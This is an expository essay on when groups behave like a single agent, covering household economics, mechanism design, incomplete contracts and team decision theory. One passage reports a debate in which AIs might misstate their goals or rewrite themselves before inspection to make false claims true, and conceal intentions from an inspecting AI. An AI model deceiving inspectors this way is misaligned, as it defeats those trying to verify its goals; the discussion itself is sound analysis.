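Economists have tested these ideas most directly on households. In the *unitary* model, a household maximises a single, fixed utility function. The members may have reached a consensus, as Samuelson supposed in 1956, or one of them may decide for everybody.

In the *collective* model, the members only have to reach Pareto-optimal decisions. The household maximises

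w₁(p, y)U₁ + w₂(p, y)U₂,

where p stands for prices and y for income. The weights may depend on both. If a wife's wage rises, for instance, she may get more say because she could manage better on her own. If the weights are constant, the collective model reduces to the unitary one.

The simplest way to tell the models apart is to change who receives the money. A unitary household pools its income, so paying a benefit to the wife rather than the husband has no effect on what the household buys. In a collective household, the payment may shift the weights.

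Shifting weights barely matter, however, if everyone in the household can pass utility to everyone else at a constant rate by handing over some private good such as cash. An efficient household then maximises the plain sum of its members' utilities, so it acts like one agent however their power changes. Chiappori and Ekeland consider this assumption unrealistic for families because it implies that parents never disagree about housing, health care or schooling, only about who gets the cash.

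### A test with price changes

A second test needs no information about who earns what. Suppose the price of tea rises by a penny, and the household gets just enough extra income to afford its old basket. The resulting change in its purchases of each good is a *compensated price response*. Economists arrange these responses in a table called the Slutsky matrix, S, with a row for each good and a column for each price.

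For a single utility maximiser, the matrix is symmetric. Raising the price of tea by a penny changes purchases of coffee by the same amount as raising the price of coffee by a penny changes purchases of tea. Both effects equal the same second derivative of the lowest cost of reaching a given level of utility, because the order of differentiation doesn't matter.

In an efficient couple, a price change can have two effects. With the weights held constant, the couple responds like one agent, which contributes a symmetric matrix Σ. The price change may also shift the weights. Only the ratio of the two weights matters, so the shift is a change in a single number. Let vⱼ be the effect of price j on that number, and uᵢ the effect of that number on purchases of good i. Then

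Sᵢⱼ = Σᵢⱼ + uᵢvⱼ.

The second term is a *rank-one* matrix, meaning that all its columns are multiples of one column. For example, suppose Alice sells beer, so a higher beer price raises her weight, and the household then drinks more tea because she likes it. This increases the response of tea consumption to the price of beer. If the price of tea affects nobody's weight, the response of beer consumption to the price of tea stays the same, so the matrix of responses is no longer symmetric.

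An efficient couple can therefore violate symmetry, but only in this restricted way. The test is to subtract from S its transpose, which is S with rows and columns swapped. The result is zero everywhere for one agent and has rank at most two for an efficient couple. With H members, the limit is 2(H − 1). Testing a couple requires data on at least five goods, because with fewer the rank can't exceed two however the household behaves. Each further member raises the requirement by two goods, so the test quickly becomes impractical as groups grow.

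### Canadian couples and British child benefit

Browning and Chiappori (1998) derived this condition in *Efficient Intra-household Allocations* and tested it on a series of Canadian household expenditure surveys. They compared people living alone with couples. For each group, they estimated how the share of spending on each good varied with prices and total spending, then checked the matrix of compensated responses.

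They rejected both symmetry and income pooling for couples, but could not reject symmetry for single people. For couples, they could not reject the weaker condition that the matrix is the sum of a symmetric matrix and a matrix of rank one. The single people serve as a control, because if badly chosen equations had caused the asymmetry, it would probably have appeared in their data too. Chiappori and Ekeland report that several later tests produced similar results.

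The evidence that couples are efficient is weaker than the evidence that they do not behave as a single agent. Passing a permissive test doesn't prove efficiency, and some models in which spouses do not cooperate imply a matrix of the same general form. In one such model, each spouse decides separately how much to contribute to shared goods, and the rank of the extra matrix can be anything from one to the number of shared goods.

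Lundberg, Pollak and Wales (1997), in *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, tested pooling directly using a British reform of the late 1970s, which replaced tax relief that had mostly gone to fathers with a substantial child allowance paid to mothers. Comparing households by how much wives earn isn't enough, because earnings depend on many of the same choices and tastes as spending. In data from the Family Expenditure Survey, spending on women's and children's clothing rose relative to men's at the time of the change. A household with one fixed utility function would have had no reason to change its spending just because the money went to a different parent.

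The timing alone doesn't prove that the reform caused the change. Hotchkiss (2005), also titled *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, replicated the result but found that childless couples, whom the reform did not affect, had also begun to spend relatively more on women's clothing. Changes in fashion or prices might explain that shift. A later analysis of household-level data covered a wider range of goods and found no similar shift among childless couples, which favoured the original conclusion.

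Evidence from childless Canadian couples also counts against pooling. In *Income and Outcomes*, Browning, Bourguignon and colleagues (1994) assumed that these couples decide efficiently, and estimated how each couple divided its spending between the partners. The division depended significantly on the partners' relative incomes and ages, and on the couple's lifetime wealth. Because the incomes weren't randomly assigned, this is weaker causal evidence than a reform can give.

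More recent studies examine how households divide their resources. Botha and Ribar (2020), in *For worse?*, used Australian survey questions that ask spouses separately about financial hardship, and found that wives reported more of it than husbands. They attributed this partly to wives' weaker preferences for spending on necessities for themselves, and found no evidence that bargaining power differed. These couples may still not act as one agent, because bargaining weights that are equal on average could shift when one spouse's income changes. *Gender inequality in expenditure Great Britain 1978 to 2019* (2025) estimates women's share of adult consumption in British households from separate records of spending on men's and women's clothing. Neither study repeats the symmetry test.

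### What moving weights reveal

Couples in these studies had not signed perfectly enforceable contracts, so their behaviour doesn't refute the claim about Alice and Bob. It does count against inferring from a group's efficiency that it must act like one agent. An efficient couple's weights may change with prices and incomes, and an outsider can detect this without seeing who gets what.

A government that wants households to spend more on children's clothes may succeed by paying mothers instead of fathers, at no extra cost. The same policy would fail if the household were a single agent with a fixed utility function over its purchases.

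If Alice and Bob shared a prior, they could prevent this by signing a complete contract before they knew future prices or who would receive which payments. A later payment to Alice would then count as income for both. Whether spouses ever bind themselves this way is a separate question.

If the weights were fixed, an economist also could not work out each member's utility function and weight from the household's totals. Chiappori and Ekeland point out that infinitely many combinations of utility functions and weights produce the same U(X). When the weights respond to prices and incomes, an economist can generally work out the members' separate preferences, provided that for each member there is at least one good that member does not consume.

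## Private information and unforeseen events

So far, Alice and Bob have mostly known each other's utilities. But members of a coalition may know as little about one another's preferences as an economist who sees only what they buy. Alice and Bob would then have to ask each other about their preferences, and either of them may lie.

Perfect enforcement doesn't prevent Bob from misreporting his tastes. An enforcer can make him sow barley because anyone can see what he sows. It could make him report his tastes honestly only if it could find out what they were. A contract can therefore depend on the weather, the crop and Bob's reports about himself, but not directly on what he wants.

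### Lying to a machine that adds up utilities

Suppose Alice and Bob build a machine that takes their reported utilities, adds them with equal weights and orders the crop with the higher total. If both report honestly, the machine follows the forecast and Bob's expected utility is 4.4. It would be 5 if they planted sunflowers every year. In a wet summer, the true totals are 12 for barley and 4 for sunflowers, so Bob can get sunflowers then too by claiming that they are worth more than 11 to him instead of 3. Alice's expected utility then falls from 6.4 to 1, even though both of them obey the contract.

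The machine could rescale each person's reports to run from 0 to 1, so that nobody gains by multiplying all their numbers by ten. But Bob can still say that he values sunflowers as highly in a wet summer as in a dry one. In a wet summer, barley then scores 1 and sunflowers score 1.1, so the lie still works.

Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, gives an example in which an object is worth either $0 or $80 to its owner and either $20 or $100 to a possible buyer. Each knows their own value and thinks the other's two values are equally likely. A mediator asks both for their values, arranges a sale whenever the buyer's reported value is higher, and sets the price halfway between the two reports. If the buyer is honest, an owner who values the object at $0 expects ½ × 10 + ½ × 50 = $30 from telling the truth. If she claims $80 instead, she makes no sale when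 the buyer's value is $20 but gets $90 when it is $100, so she expects ½ × 90 = $45.

The mediator can remove the incentive to lie by sometimes refusing to arrange a sale. In Myerson's best plan, if one side is keen to trade and the other is not, the sale goes ahead only five times in six, at the reluctant side's value. A keen owner then expects $33.33 whether she lies or not. In the sixth case, the two keep to "no sale" even though their reports have shown that a sale would create a gain. This requires a binding contract, because the incentive to lie would return if they could reopen the deal. A single agent would have no reason to commit itself to forgoing a gain in this way.

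### The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that in a large class of cases no procedure avoids this kind of waste. Their theorem makes the following assumptions about a buyer and a seller of a single object:

- Each knows their own value and treats the other's as an independent random draw from a known range.
- Every value within each range is possible, and the two ranges overlap.
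- Both value money linearly, and nobody else puts money in.
- Each can refuse to take part if, knowing their own value, they expect to lose.

Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure leads to a sale exactly when the buyer's value is higher.

The theorem covers every possible procedure, including those in which people lie, because of the *revelation principle*. Any procedure can be replaced by a mediator who asks people for their true values, works out the lies they would rationally have told in the original procedure, and carries out the outcome those lies would have produced. Nobody would gain by deceiving the mediator, since anyone who did could have gained by lying differently in the original procedure. So it is enough to check schemes in which honesty is each person's best strategy.

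Suppose Alice owns a plough that is worth s to her and b to Bob, and each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A single agent who knew both values would give Bob the plough whenever b is greater than s, for an average gain of 1/6.

An honest scheme has to leave Alice enough profit that she doesn't overstate s. If her value is slightly lower, her profit must be higher by about that difference multiplied by her chance of selling, or she would pretend that her value had not fallen. Adding up these amounts over her whole range shows that her expected profit is at least the average of s, counting only the cases where they trade. By the same argument, Bob's expected profit is at least the average of 1 − b over those cases. Both profits have to come out of the gain b − s, so on average, when they trade,

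b − s ≥ s + (1 − b), which means that b − s ≥ ½.

If they trade whenever b is greater than s, the average gap is only 1/3. To raise it to 1/2, they have to give up some trades, and they lose least by giving up those with the smallest gaps. If they trade only when the gap exceeds g, the average gap is g + (1 − g)/3, which equals 1/2 when g is 1/4.

| | Single agent who knows both values | Best honest scheme |
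|---|---|---|
| Trades when | b > s | b > s + 1/4 |
| Chance of a trade | 1/2 | 9/32 |
| Average gain per trade | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Expected gain | 1/6 | 9/64 |

Alice and Bob therefore lose about 16% of the possible gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite point out that simple haggling can reach the best achievable result, in a game that Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson had studied. Alice and Bob name prices at the same moment, and if Bob's is higher, they trade at the average. In one equilibrium, Alice asks for 2s/3 + 1/4 and Bob offers 2b/3 + 1/12, where s is the plough's value to her and b is its value to him. If s is 0.3 and b is 0.5, she asks for 0.45 and he offers about 0.42, so they don't trade, even though both could have gained.

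The result depends on the assumption about money. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) replaces it with the assumption that the object is a normal good, meaning that people will pay more for it as they get richer. The paper shows that efficient trade is then possible if people's utility functions don't respond too strongly to their private information.

### Signing before anyone knows

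The freedom to refuse matters even more for a coalition. Myerson and Satterthwaite note that Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet had already found schemes in which people report their values honestly and the efficient trade always happens. But some people who already know their own values would lose by joining.

For the plough, one such scheme gives it to Bob whenever he reports a higher value than Alice does. Whatever happens to the plough, he pays her

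1/4 + (b² − s²)/2,

where b and s are the reported values. If Bob reports r, he gets the plough with probability r. His expected utility is therefore br − r²/2 minus a constant, which is highest when r equals his true value b. Alice's best report is also the truth.

Before either knows what the plough will be worth to them, each expects to gain 1/12, so both are willing to sign, and together they expect to gain the full 1/6. If Bob later finds that he has no use for a plough, he expects to lose 1/12 and would like to leave, but the contract binds him. A coalition that signs early enough can therefore act like a single agent who knows both values.

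If Bob had known from the start that his value was below about 0.41, he wouldn't have signed. Agents who already know their goals when they start to bargain can refuse for the same reason, and perfect enforcement doesn't prevent this because it applies only after they sign.

### Adjusted utilities

A different single agent does behave like the coalition that misses small trades. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that, for a wide class of ranges and probabilities, the best scheme compares adjusted values instead of real ones. For the plough, the adjusted values are

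Alice: 4s/3

Bob: (4b − 1)/3.

Bob's adjusted value is higher than Alice's exactly when b exceeds s by more than 1/4. If the plough is worth 0.3 to Alice and 0.5 to Bob, their adjusted values are 0.4 and about 0.33, so Alice keeps it.

Myerson's *Bayesian equilibrium and incentive-compatibility* extends the idea to other problems under the name *virtual utility*. If an honest scheme is one that no other honest scheme improves on for the members, it maximises a weighted sum of their virtual utilities. A member's virtual utility exaggerates the difference between that member and anyone who would be tempted to impersonate them. Suppose a seller of good wares would accept $40, and a seller of bad wares would like to pass them off as good. The scheme treats the first seller as if she needed $50, which removes the apparent gain from selling to the buyer.

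This restores a version of the one-agent description that can be used to predict which trades will happen. Anyone who knows the members' utilities, their weights and what they believe about one another can make those predictions by calculating the adjusted values. But this agent differs from the one in the weighted-sum version of the claim. If Alice has no use for the plough, any agent that puts positive weight on Bob's real utility will give it to him, however little he values it, whereas this coalition leaves it with her unless his value is above 1/4.

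The adjusted values depend on what the members might have wanted as well as what they do want. Suppose the plough is worth 0.4 to Alice and 0.6 to Bob. With the original ranges, they don't trade. If everyone had known that Alice's value was at most 0.5 and Bob's at least 0.5, they would have traded at a fixed price of 0.5, even though their tastes were the same.

Maximising virtual utility also does not determine what the coalition does when options tie. In one of the best schemes for the good and bad wares, the seller sells exactly one third of her supply if it is good. An agent that maximised virtual utility would be indifferent between selling a third of it, all of it or none. The scheme sets the fraction at one third to discourage a seller of bad wares from lying about their quality.

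### Asking and inspecting

This problem is one reason Ngo expects coalitions to adopt procedures that reward honesty, even if the result doesn't look like a single maximiser. He argues that someone who knew every member's utilities could build an agent that averages them, but the members can't, because in general they can learn one another's utilities only by asking.

For votes about values, he favours the random dictator rule. A member can't gain by lying under it, because a ballot matters only if the lottery picks it. But here too, the rule that keeps members honest can leave them all worse off. If a whole cake is again worth 30 and half a cake 20, Alice and Bob each vote to have it all and expect 15, though splitting it in half would have given them 20 each.

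Ngo compares this to a marriage. One spouse could make every decision and give full weight to the other's interests, which would avoid inconsistent choices, but the other spouse would rarely trust the arrangement. He thinks countries accept the inefficiency of democratic competition for much the same reason. A perfectly enforceable contract could bind the spouse in charge, but only if someone could check whether she was giving the other's interests full weight.

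Dai replied that AIs may not have to rely on one another's word, since they could inspect a successor's code while building it together. The first of Ngo's two objections was that inspection shows what an agent wants only if its code contains an explicit utility function. If the agent is a neural network that nobody can interpret, the other side can read every weight and still not know its goals.

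His second objection applies even to readable agents. An AI might claim that it gets very angry without cake, then rewrite itself before the inspection to make the claim true. Bob could likewise change himself so that barley in a wet summer was worth −10 to him. Barley would then score 10 − 10 = 0 and sunflowers 4, so the merged agent would sow sunflowers every year. An inspector would find nothing false in Bob's report, and Bob would get 5 instead of 4.4 by his original goals.

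Dai answered that the merger should then depend on each side's original utility function, which the other might infer from its training records. He expected a superintelligent AI to make a good guess from such records and simulations. Ngo doubted this, because an equally intelligent AI can put as much effort into deceiving as the other puts into detecting. Its behaviour when it was less capable might not help either, since a sincere change of goals can look just like improved concealment. Another commenter suggested that AIs would want to develop a way to reveal their workings to each other simultaneously, because those that could prove their honesty would get better deals.

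In the plough example, reliable inspection would raise the expected gain from 9/64 to 1/6, so Alice and Bob would together pay up to 5/192, or about 0.026, for it. They don't need complete transparency to get this benefit. If an inspection showed only that Alice's value was below one half and Bob's above it, a fixed price would be enough. Ngo's second objection is harder to answer with better inspection, because the goals an inspector would find in Bob are the altered ones.

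Dai also worried that if agents with explicit utility functions can merge easily, others will rush to rewrite themselves in that form before they understand what they want. Ngo thought readable goals mattered more than whether an agent maximises expected utility. He pointed out that companies, which come close to having the explicit goal of shareholder value, merge fairly easily. Royal marriages could likewise unite countries because a royal family's interests were simpler than a whole people's.

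### Why contracts have gaps

Even if Alice and Bob knew everything about each other's preferences, their contract might be *incomplete*. For example, "sow by the forecast" doesn't cover what to do when the road builder makes his offer.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) collects the reasons economists and lawyers have given for gaps in contracts. People can't think of everything, and drafting a clause for each event they do think of takes effort. Courts can't verify some events. The parties may also prefer to wait until they know more, then renegotiate or let a judge fill the gap. Sometimes one party deliberately doesn't ask for a clause, because asking would hint at what that party knows. If Bob asked for a clause about road builders, Alice might suspect that he had heard of a planned road.

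These reasons don't fully explain why contracts omit events that are easy to foresee and describe. In *More is Less*, Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart (2023) note that few contracts in 2020 specified what should happen in a pandemic, and they know of no rush to add such clauses since. They suggest that including a clause about one event can make it harder to agree about another. In their model, if a party gets less than it feels entitled to, it follows the letter of the contract but performs grudgingly, which hurts the other party.

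Suppose an unforeseen event creates a gain of 100, and each side feels entitled to 60 of it. If they split it equally, each gets 10 less than it feels entitled to. If each then performs grudgingly and does the other 5 of damage, half its own shortfall, they lose 10 of the 100 between them. Extra clauses can make this worse, because each side may treat a different clause as the natural starting point for the new bargain. Perfect enforcement doesn't stop grudging performance, which takes forms that the contract can't specify.

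### Who decides when the contract is silent

When a contract leaves a gap, someone still has to decide what to do. The economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore based a theory of ownership on this point, defining ownership of an asset as the right to decide how to use it wherever a contract doesn't specify. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use the broader term *control rights* for authority over any decision that an enforceable contract doesn't cover.

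Suppose money counts equally for Alice and Bob, and the road builder offers 10 for half the field. Losing it would cost Alice 4 and Bob 8, a total of 12, so a merged agent with equal weights would refuse. If Alice has control and would keep the payment, she gains 6 by selling, but Bob would rather pay her 7 to refuse than lose 8. If Bob has control and would keep the payment, he gains 2 by selling, but Alice would rather pay him 3 to refuse than lose 4. Either way they keep the field, and control determines only who pays whom.

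This depends on each knowing what the other stands to lose. If only Bob knows how much he would lose, Alice may hold out for more than 8, and the sale may go through even though it makes the pair worse off.

Control also affects what members do beforehand. Suppose Bob could spend 3 on improving the soil, in a way no court could verify, and this would add 5 to the value of some future use that the contract doesn't mention. If Alice has control over that use, she can demand half of the 5 before she allows it. Bob would get back only 2.5, so he doesn't improve the soil. If he has control, he keeps the 5 and makes the investment, as a merged agent would. Under Grossman, Hart and Moore's theory, control should therefore go to the member whose investment matters most.

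Ownership can determine whether private information causes waste. In Myerson's example, no honest scheme is fully efficient if the person who values the object at either $0 or $80 owns it. If the other person owns it, a fixed price of $50 achieves full efficiency, because the two trade exactly when the owner values it at $20 and the buyer at $80. A single agent would put the object to the same use whoever had owned it first.

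Myerson also shows why a group may need to give someone a personal stake. A project costs 100 and pays 240 if it succeeds. The chance of success is one half if the manager is diligent, but one quarter if he abuses his position for a hidden benefit worth 30. With a diligent manager, the project earns 20 on average. But if he has nothing to lose, the group must pay him at least 120 for success to keep him diligent. That costs 60 on average and turns the profit into a loss of 40. The group can profit only if he puts up more than 40 of his own wealth, which he loses if the project fails. A coalition that can't observe the manager's effort, and can't find one with that much to put up, will therefore turn down a project that a single agent would accept.

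### A merged agent and a coalition face a surprise

When something unforeseen happens, a coalition without an agreed way to fill the gap has to bargain again. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield stress that the old contract sets the terms of this bargain. Anyone who does well under the old contract can demand payment for giving it up, even if a change would benefit the group. The new contract may also correspond to different Pareto weights from the old one.

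A merged agent has no members to buy out, so if its utility function covers the new situation, it compares the options and acts, using the same weights as before. But a utility function can have gaps too. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that designers misspecify the goals of AI systems for much the same reasons that people write incomplete contracts. If Alice and Bob defined the composite only in terms of crops and weather, it might count the road builder's payment and ignore the lost land. The merged agent would then sell the field at once, against the wishes of both Alice and Bob. A coalition would take longer to decide, but Alice and Bob could both object to the sale.

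They could try to combine the advantages of both by adding a clause that tells them to choose the option with the highest weighted sum of their utilities in any situation the contract doesn't mention. In principle, this makes the contract complete and keeps the weights fixed. But to apply the clause, they need to know what half the field is worth to each of them, and Bob has a reason to exaggerate his loss, just as he had a reason to lie to the machine. The clause therefore makes them act like a merged agent only if they can verify each other's utilities for outcomes that neither had considered when they signed.

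## When members cannot communicate

Alice and Bob can fail to act like a single agent even when neither has anything to gain by lying. Suppose they want the same outcomes, hold the same beliefs and keep every promise, but work in different places and can't exchange messages. Each then has to act without knowing what the other has seen.

Economists call the study of such groups *team theory*. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed it in the 1950s, in papers such as *Economic Theory of Teams. Chapter 2* (1958). In *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, Radner (2018) defines a team as decision-makers who share interests and beliefs but control different decisions, which they may base on different information. A coalition with a shared prior and a contract with fixed Pareto weights acts as a team in this sense. Bob may still prefer sunflowers, but under the contract he and Alice both act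 for the composite utility function.

### Two flags

Suppose Alice and Bob live in separate valleys. Each morning, each valley has a 50% chance of rain, independently of the other. Each of them sees only the weather in their own valley and raises a white or a red flag. A pilot who flies over both valleys pays them a prize if the flags match, except when it is raining in both valleys. In that case he pays only if the flags differ.

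With a telephone, they can win every time using a single yes-or-no message from Alice to Bob. Alice tells Bob whether it is raining in her valley and always raises white. Bob raises red only if it is raining in both valleys.

Without a telephone, a plan consists of four instructions: Alice's flag in dry weather (a₀) and in rain (a₁), and Bob's flag in dry weather (b₀) and in rain (b₁).

| Alice's valley | Bob's valley | They win if |
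|---|---|---|
| Dry | Dry | a₀ = b₀ |
| Dry | Rain | a₀ = b₁ |
| Rain | Dry | a₁ = b₀ |
| Rain | Rain | a₁ ≠ b₁ |

No plan meets all four conditions. The first three imply that a₁ = b₀ = a₀ = b₁, which contradicts the fourth. The four cases are equally likely, so no plan wins more than 3/4 of the time. The coalition reaches 3/4 if both members always raise a white flag. Tossing coins doesn't help, because a randomised plan just picks at random among plans that each win at most 3/4 of the time.

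### One agent with all the observations

Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, studied teams in which sending messages carries no penalty, messages arrive instantly and without errors, and members remember everything. They proved that such a team can't do better than to have every member report every observation. Members with full reports can match the results of any other scheme, even one with fewer or misleading messages, because each can work out what those other messages would have been and act as if they had arrived.

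When every member has every observation, the team can follow exactly the same policies as a single agent that makes all the observations and chooses all the actions, so the two have the same best policy. The proof relies on the members having a common goal, since a member with private aims might withhold information.

If each message lowers the team's utility, the team also has to plan when to send one. Suppose the pilot's prize is worth 1 and each message subtracts c. Alice needs to write to Bob only when it rains in her valley, because he can infer from her silence that it is dry. They then win every time and send a message on half of the days, so the plan is worth 1 − c/2 on average. If c is less than 1/2, this is better than never writing.

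### One agent that forgets

A team without messages also corresponds to a single agent, but one that forgets. Suppose one keeper looks after both flags. She checks the weather in the first valley, raises a flag, and forgets the weather and her choice on the way to the second valley, where she does the same. So her second choice can't depend on what she saw in the first valley. She can follow exactly the same plans as Alice and Bob, so she also wins at most 3/4 of the time.

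Game theorists call this kind of forgetting *imperfect recall*. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used it in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) to treat bridge as a game with two players instead of four. Bridge partners win or lose together but may not tell each other their cards. We can picture a partnership as a single player who looks at one hand, bids, and has forgotten that hand by the time she looks at the other. She still remembers the bids, which everyone at the table hears. *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan, 2020) uses the same picture to study how hard bridge is for a computer.

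Brandenburger and La Mura (2011), in *Team Decision Problems with Classical and Quantum Signals*, credit Marschak and Radner with noting the equivalence for teams in general. A game tree shows every possible sequence of moves and groups together the points that a player can't tell apart. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) turns a team into one player mechanically, by erasing the labels that show which member moves at each point.

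Both correspondences leave the composite utility function unchanged. The agent with all the observations and the forgetful agent differ only in what they know when they act.

### When a shared coin helps

Members who can't exchange messages may still share a random result. They can toss a coin before they part, or agree to derive a random number from the time on a clock that they can all see.

Brandenburger and La Mura prove that a shared coin never raises the best expected utility of a team that faces no opponent, provided that the coin carries no information about the world and no two decisions in the same run of play look identical to the team. This is because, as in the flag game, the coin only selects among plans that the team could have followed anyway. Members with different goals may still want a shared coin to compromise between two policies.

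A shared coin is valuable when the members face an opponent. Suppose Alice and Bob each secretly choose heads or tails while a rival names a side. They win if they choose the same side and the rival names the other. If they both choose the side on which a shared fair coin lands, they win half the time whatever the rival does.

Now suppose they toss separate coins, which may be biased. Alice chooses heads with probability p and Bob with probability q. They win with probability pq if the rival names tails, and with probability (1 − p)(1 − q) if the rival names heads. The product of these two numbers is

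p(1 − p) × q(1 − q),

which is at most 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. The smaller of the two numbers is therefore at most 1/4, and a rival who knows the odds can hold Alice and Bob to it. Two fair coins achieve exactly 1/4.

Farina (2021), in *Correlated strategies and team coordination*, analyses the same game with the rival's sides relabelled and shows that without a shared coin it matters who commits first. If the rival must announce the odds of each guess first, Alice and Bob can both choose the side the rival is less likely to name, and they win at least half the time. If Alice and Bob must announce their odds first, they win only a quarter of the time. The order makes no difference for a single player with a normal memory in a game like this.

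The maximum loss grows with the size of the team. In *Team–maxmin equilibrium*, Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2016) prove that in games with n players, one of whom is the team's opponent, and m actions per player, losing the shared coin can divide the team's guaranteed payoff by up to mⁿ⁻². For two members with two actions each, the factor is 2, as in the coin game. For four members with ten actions each, it can reach 1,000.

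A perfectly enforceable contract can require members to choose their plans with a shared coin toss. Farina describes team members who write several complete plans, seal them in envelopes, and secretly pick one at random just before the game. If Alice and Bob do this, they act against their rival like a single player who picks a plan at random and remembers which one, whereas if they toss separate coins, they act like a player who forgets even its own coin tosses.

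### Copies that follow the same instructions

Brandenburger and La Mura also describe a job with two steps. Two workers each act once, and neither knows whether the other has already acted. Doing the steps in the right order is worth 4, doing the first step twice is worth 1, and starting with the second step is worth 0.

Suppose the workers are two copies of one computer program. They have the same instructions and nothing that tells them apart. If both always do the first step, they get 1. If each does the first step with probability p, independently of the other, they get

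4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

on average. This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. They do better still with a pair of signals, one of which comes up heads and the other tails. The copy that sees heads does the first step and the other does the second. They get the order right half the time, for an average of 2.

Alice and Bob don't need such signals, because their contract can refer to them by name. If each is equally likely to act first, "Alice does the first step and Bob the second" is also worth 2.

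Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* that AI systems often run as many copies with different information, and that treating these copies as one agent can still be useful. In their example, a recommendation system runs on many people's phones, which act independently for a day. If every phone followed the same fixed rule, all users would see the same content and the system would learn little, so each phone should choose at random, which an agent with perfect memory and no opponent never needs to do.

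### Stronger correlations than a coin can give

The bound of 3/4 in the flag game assumes ordinary coins and clocks. Quantum physics allows pairs of *entangled* particles, whose measurement results agree and disagree in patterns that no shared coin can produce. Measuring one particle sends no message to the other side, but if Alice and Bob each had one particle of such a pair, they could win about 85% of the time.

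Brandenburger and La Mura apply this to two traders, far apart, who each have to sell one of three equally likely assets. Each must pick one of two markets without knowing what the other is selling. If they choose the same market, they gain m when their assets differ but lose heavily when their assets match. When the possible loss is large, the best plan without entanglement earns 4m/9 on average, and entangled particles raise this to m/2. *The Quantum Advantage in Decentralized Control* (2022) gives a similar result for two agents who estimate the same quantity from separate noisy readings. Shared coin flips do not improve their accuracy, but entanglement does.

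A team with entangled particles can therefore outperform the forgetful keeper, who uses ordinary coins, but it still can't match an agent with all the observations.

### Why planning becomes harder

The best plan is also much harder to find without communication. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) compare one agent that sees only part of the world's state with two or more agents that see different parts and share a reward. For both cases, they ask whether some policy earns at least a given total reward over a limited number of steps.

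For one agent, the problem is *PSPACE-complete*, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. For two or more agents, it is *NEXP-complete*, which puts it among the hardest problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. No algorithm can solve every case of a NEXP-complete problem in polynomial time. Bernstein and colleagues expect the worst cases to take doubly exponential time, compared with exponential time for a single agent.

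The proof uses a puzzle about tiling an enormous square floor, with rules about which tiles may lie side by side. Each of two agents learns one position on the floor and names a tile for it, without knowing the other's position. If the positions are the same, the tiles must be the same, and if the positions are adjacent, the tiles must fit. Any two positions can come up, so the agents are certain to succeed only if they have agreed on a correct tiling of the whole floor. If they could talk, they would only need to find two tiles that fit.

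Pynadath and Tambe classify team problems by what the members observe. Together with the result of Bernstein and colleagues for three or more agents, their theorems give the following picture, in which the classes run from P (easiest) through NP and PSPACE to NEXP:

| What the members observe | No messages | Free messages |
|---|---|---|
| Only part of the state, even together | NEXP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
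| The whole state, but only together | NEXP-complete for three or more members | P-complete |
| The whole state, each on their own | P-complete | P-complete |
| Nothing | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Messages make no difference in the last two rows, because the members have nothing to tell one another. If members can send messages but incur a penalty for doing so, the problem in the first row remains NEXP-complete in general. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that, without messages, the problem in the second row drops to NP-complete if each member's actions affect only that member's own part of the world and observations.

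Alice and Bob may therefore be unable to find the policy that maximizes their composite utility function. If they settle for a plan when another would have been better for both, their choice does not maximize a weighted sum of their utilities for any positive Pareto weights.

### A coordinator who knows only what everyone knows

Most real groups communicate a little. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) shows that many such groups each correspond to a single agent with a perfect memory. This agent is an imagined coordinator who knows only the *common information*, which is what every member knows. At each step, the coordinator chooses a *prescription* for each member rather than an action. A prescription is a rule that turns the member's private information into an action, such as "raise red if it is raining and white if it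 is dry".

Suppose both valleys hear a radio announce one of two reports each morning. Alice's flag can now depend on the report and on her own weather, so she has four possible situations and 2⁴ = 16 possible plans. Bob also has 16, which makes 256 joint plans to compare. But the coordinator can treat the two reports separately. After each one, it has four possible prescriptions for Alice and four for Bob, or 16 pairs, so it compares only 32 pairs in all.

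Nayyar and colleagues prove that every plan for the members corresponds to a plan for the coordinator with the same expected result, and vice versa. The coordinator faces an ordinary single-agent problem. It holds beliefs about the world and about what the members have privately seen, and updates those beliefs as the common information grows. The prescriptions depend only on what everyone knows, so Alice and Bob can each work them out alone, and nobody has to act as the coordinator.

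The two earlier correspondences are the extreme cases. If Alice and Bob share every observation at once, no private information remains for the prescriptions to depend on, so they become plain actions and the coordinator is the agent with all the observations. If they share nothing, the coordinator learns nothing, so it can write out the whole plan on the first day.

The method covers members who share everything after a fixed delay, who pool their records at regular intervals, or who see one another's actions but not observations. According to the overview *Decentralized stochastic control* (2013), it applies to a subclass of decentralised systems. It also doesn't remove the underlying difficulty. If Alice has seen ten private yes-or-no facts, she could be in any of 1,024 situations, and the coordinator must choose among 2¹⁰²⁴ prescriptions for her flag.

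### Recent work on forgetful agents

Tewolde and colleagues study the forgetful agent directly. They show that finding its best plan is NP-hard even in games only three moves deep, whereas an agent with perfect memory can find its best plan in polynomial time. These results look milder than those of Bernstein and colleagues because Tewolde and colleagues measure difficulty relative to the size of the full game tree, which can be exponentially larger than a compact description of the same problem.

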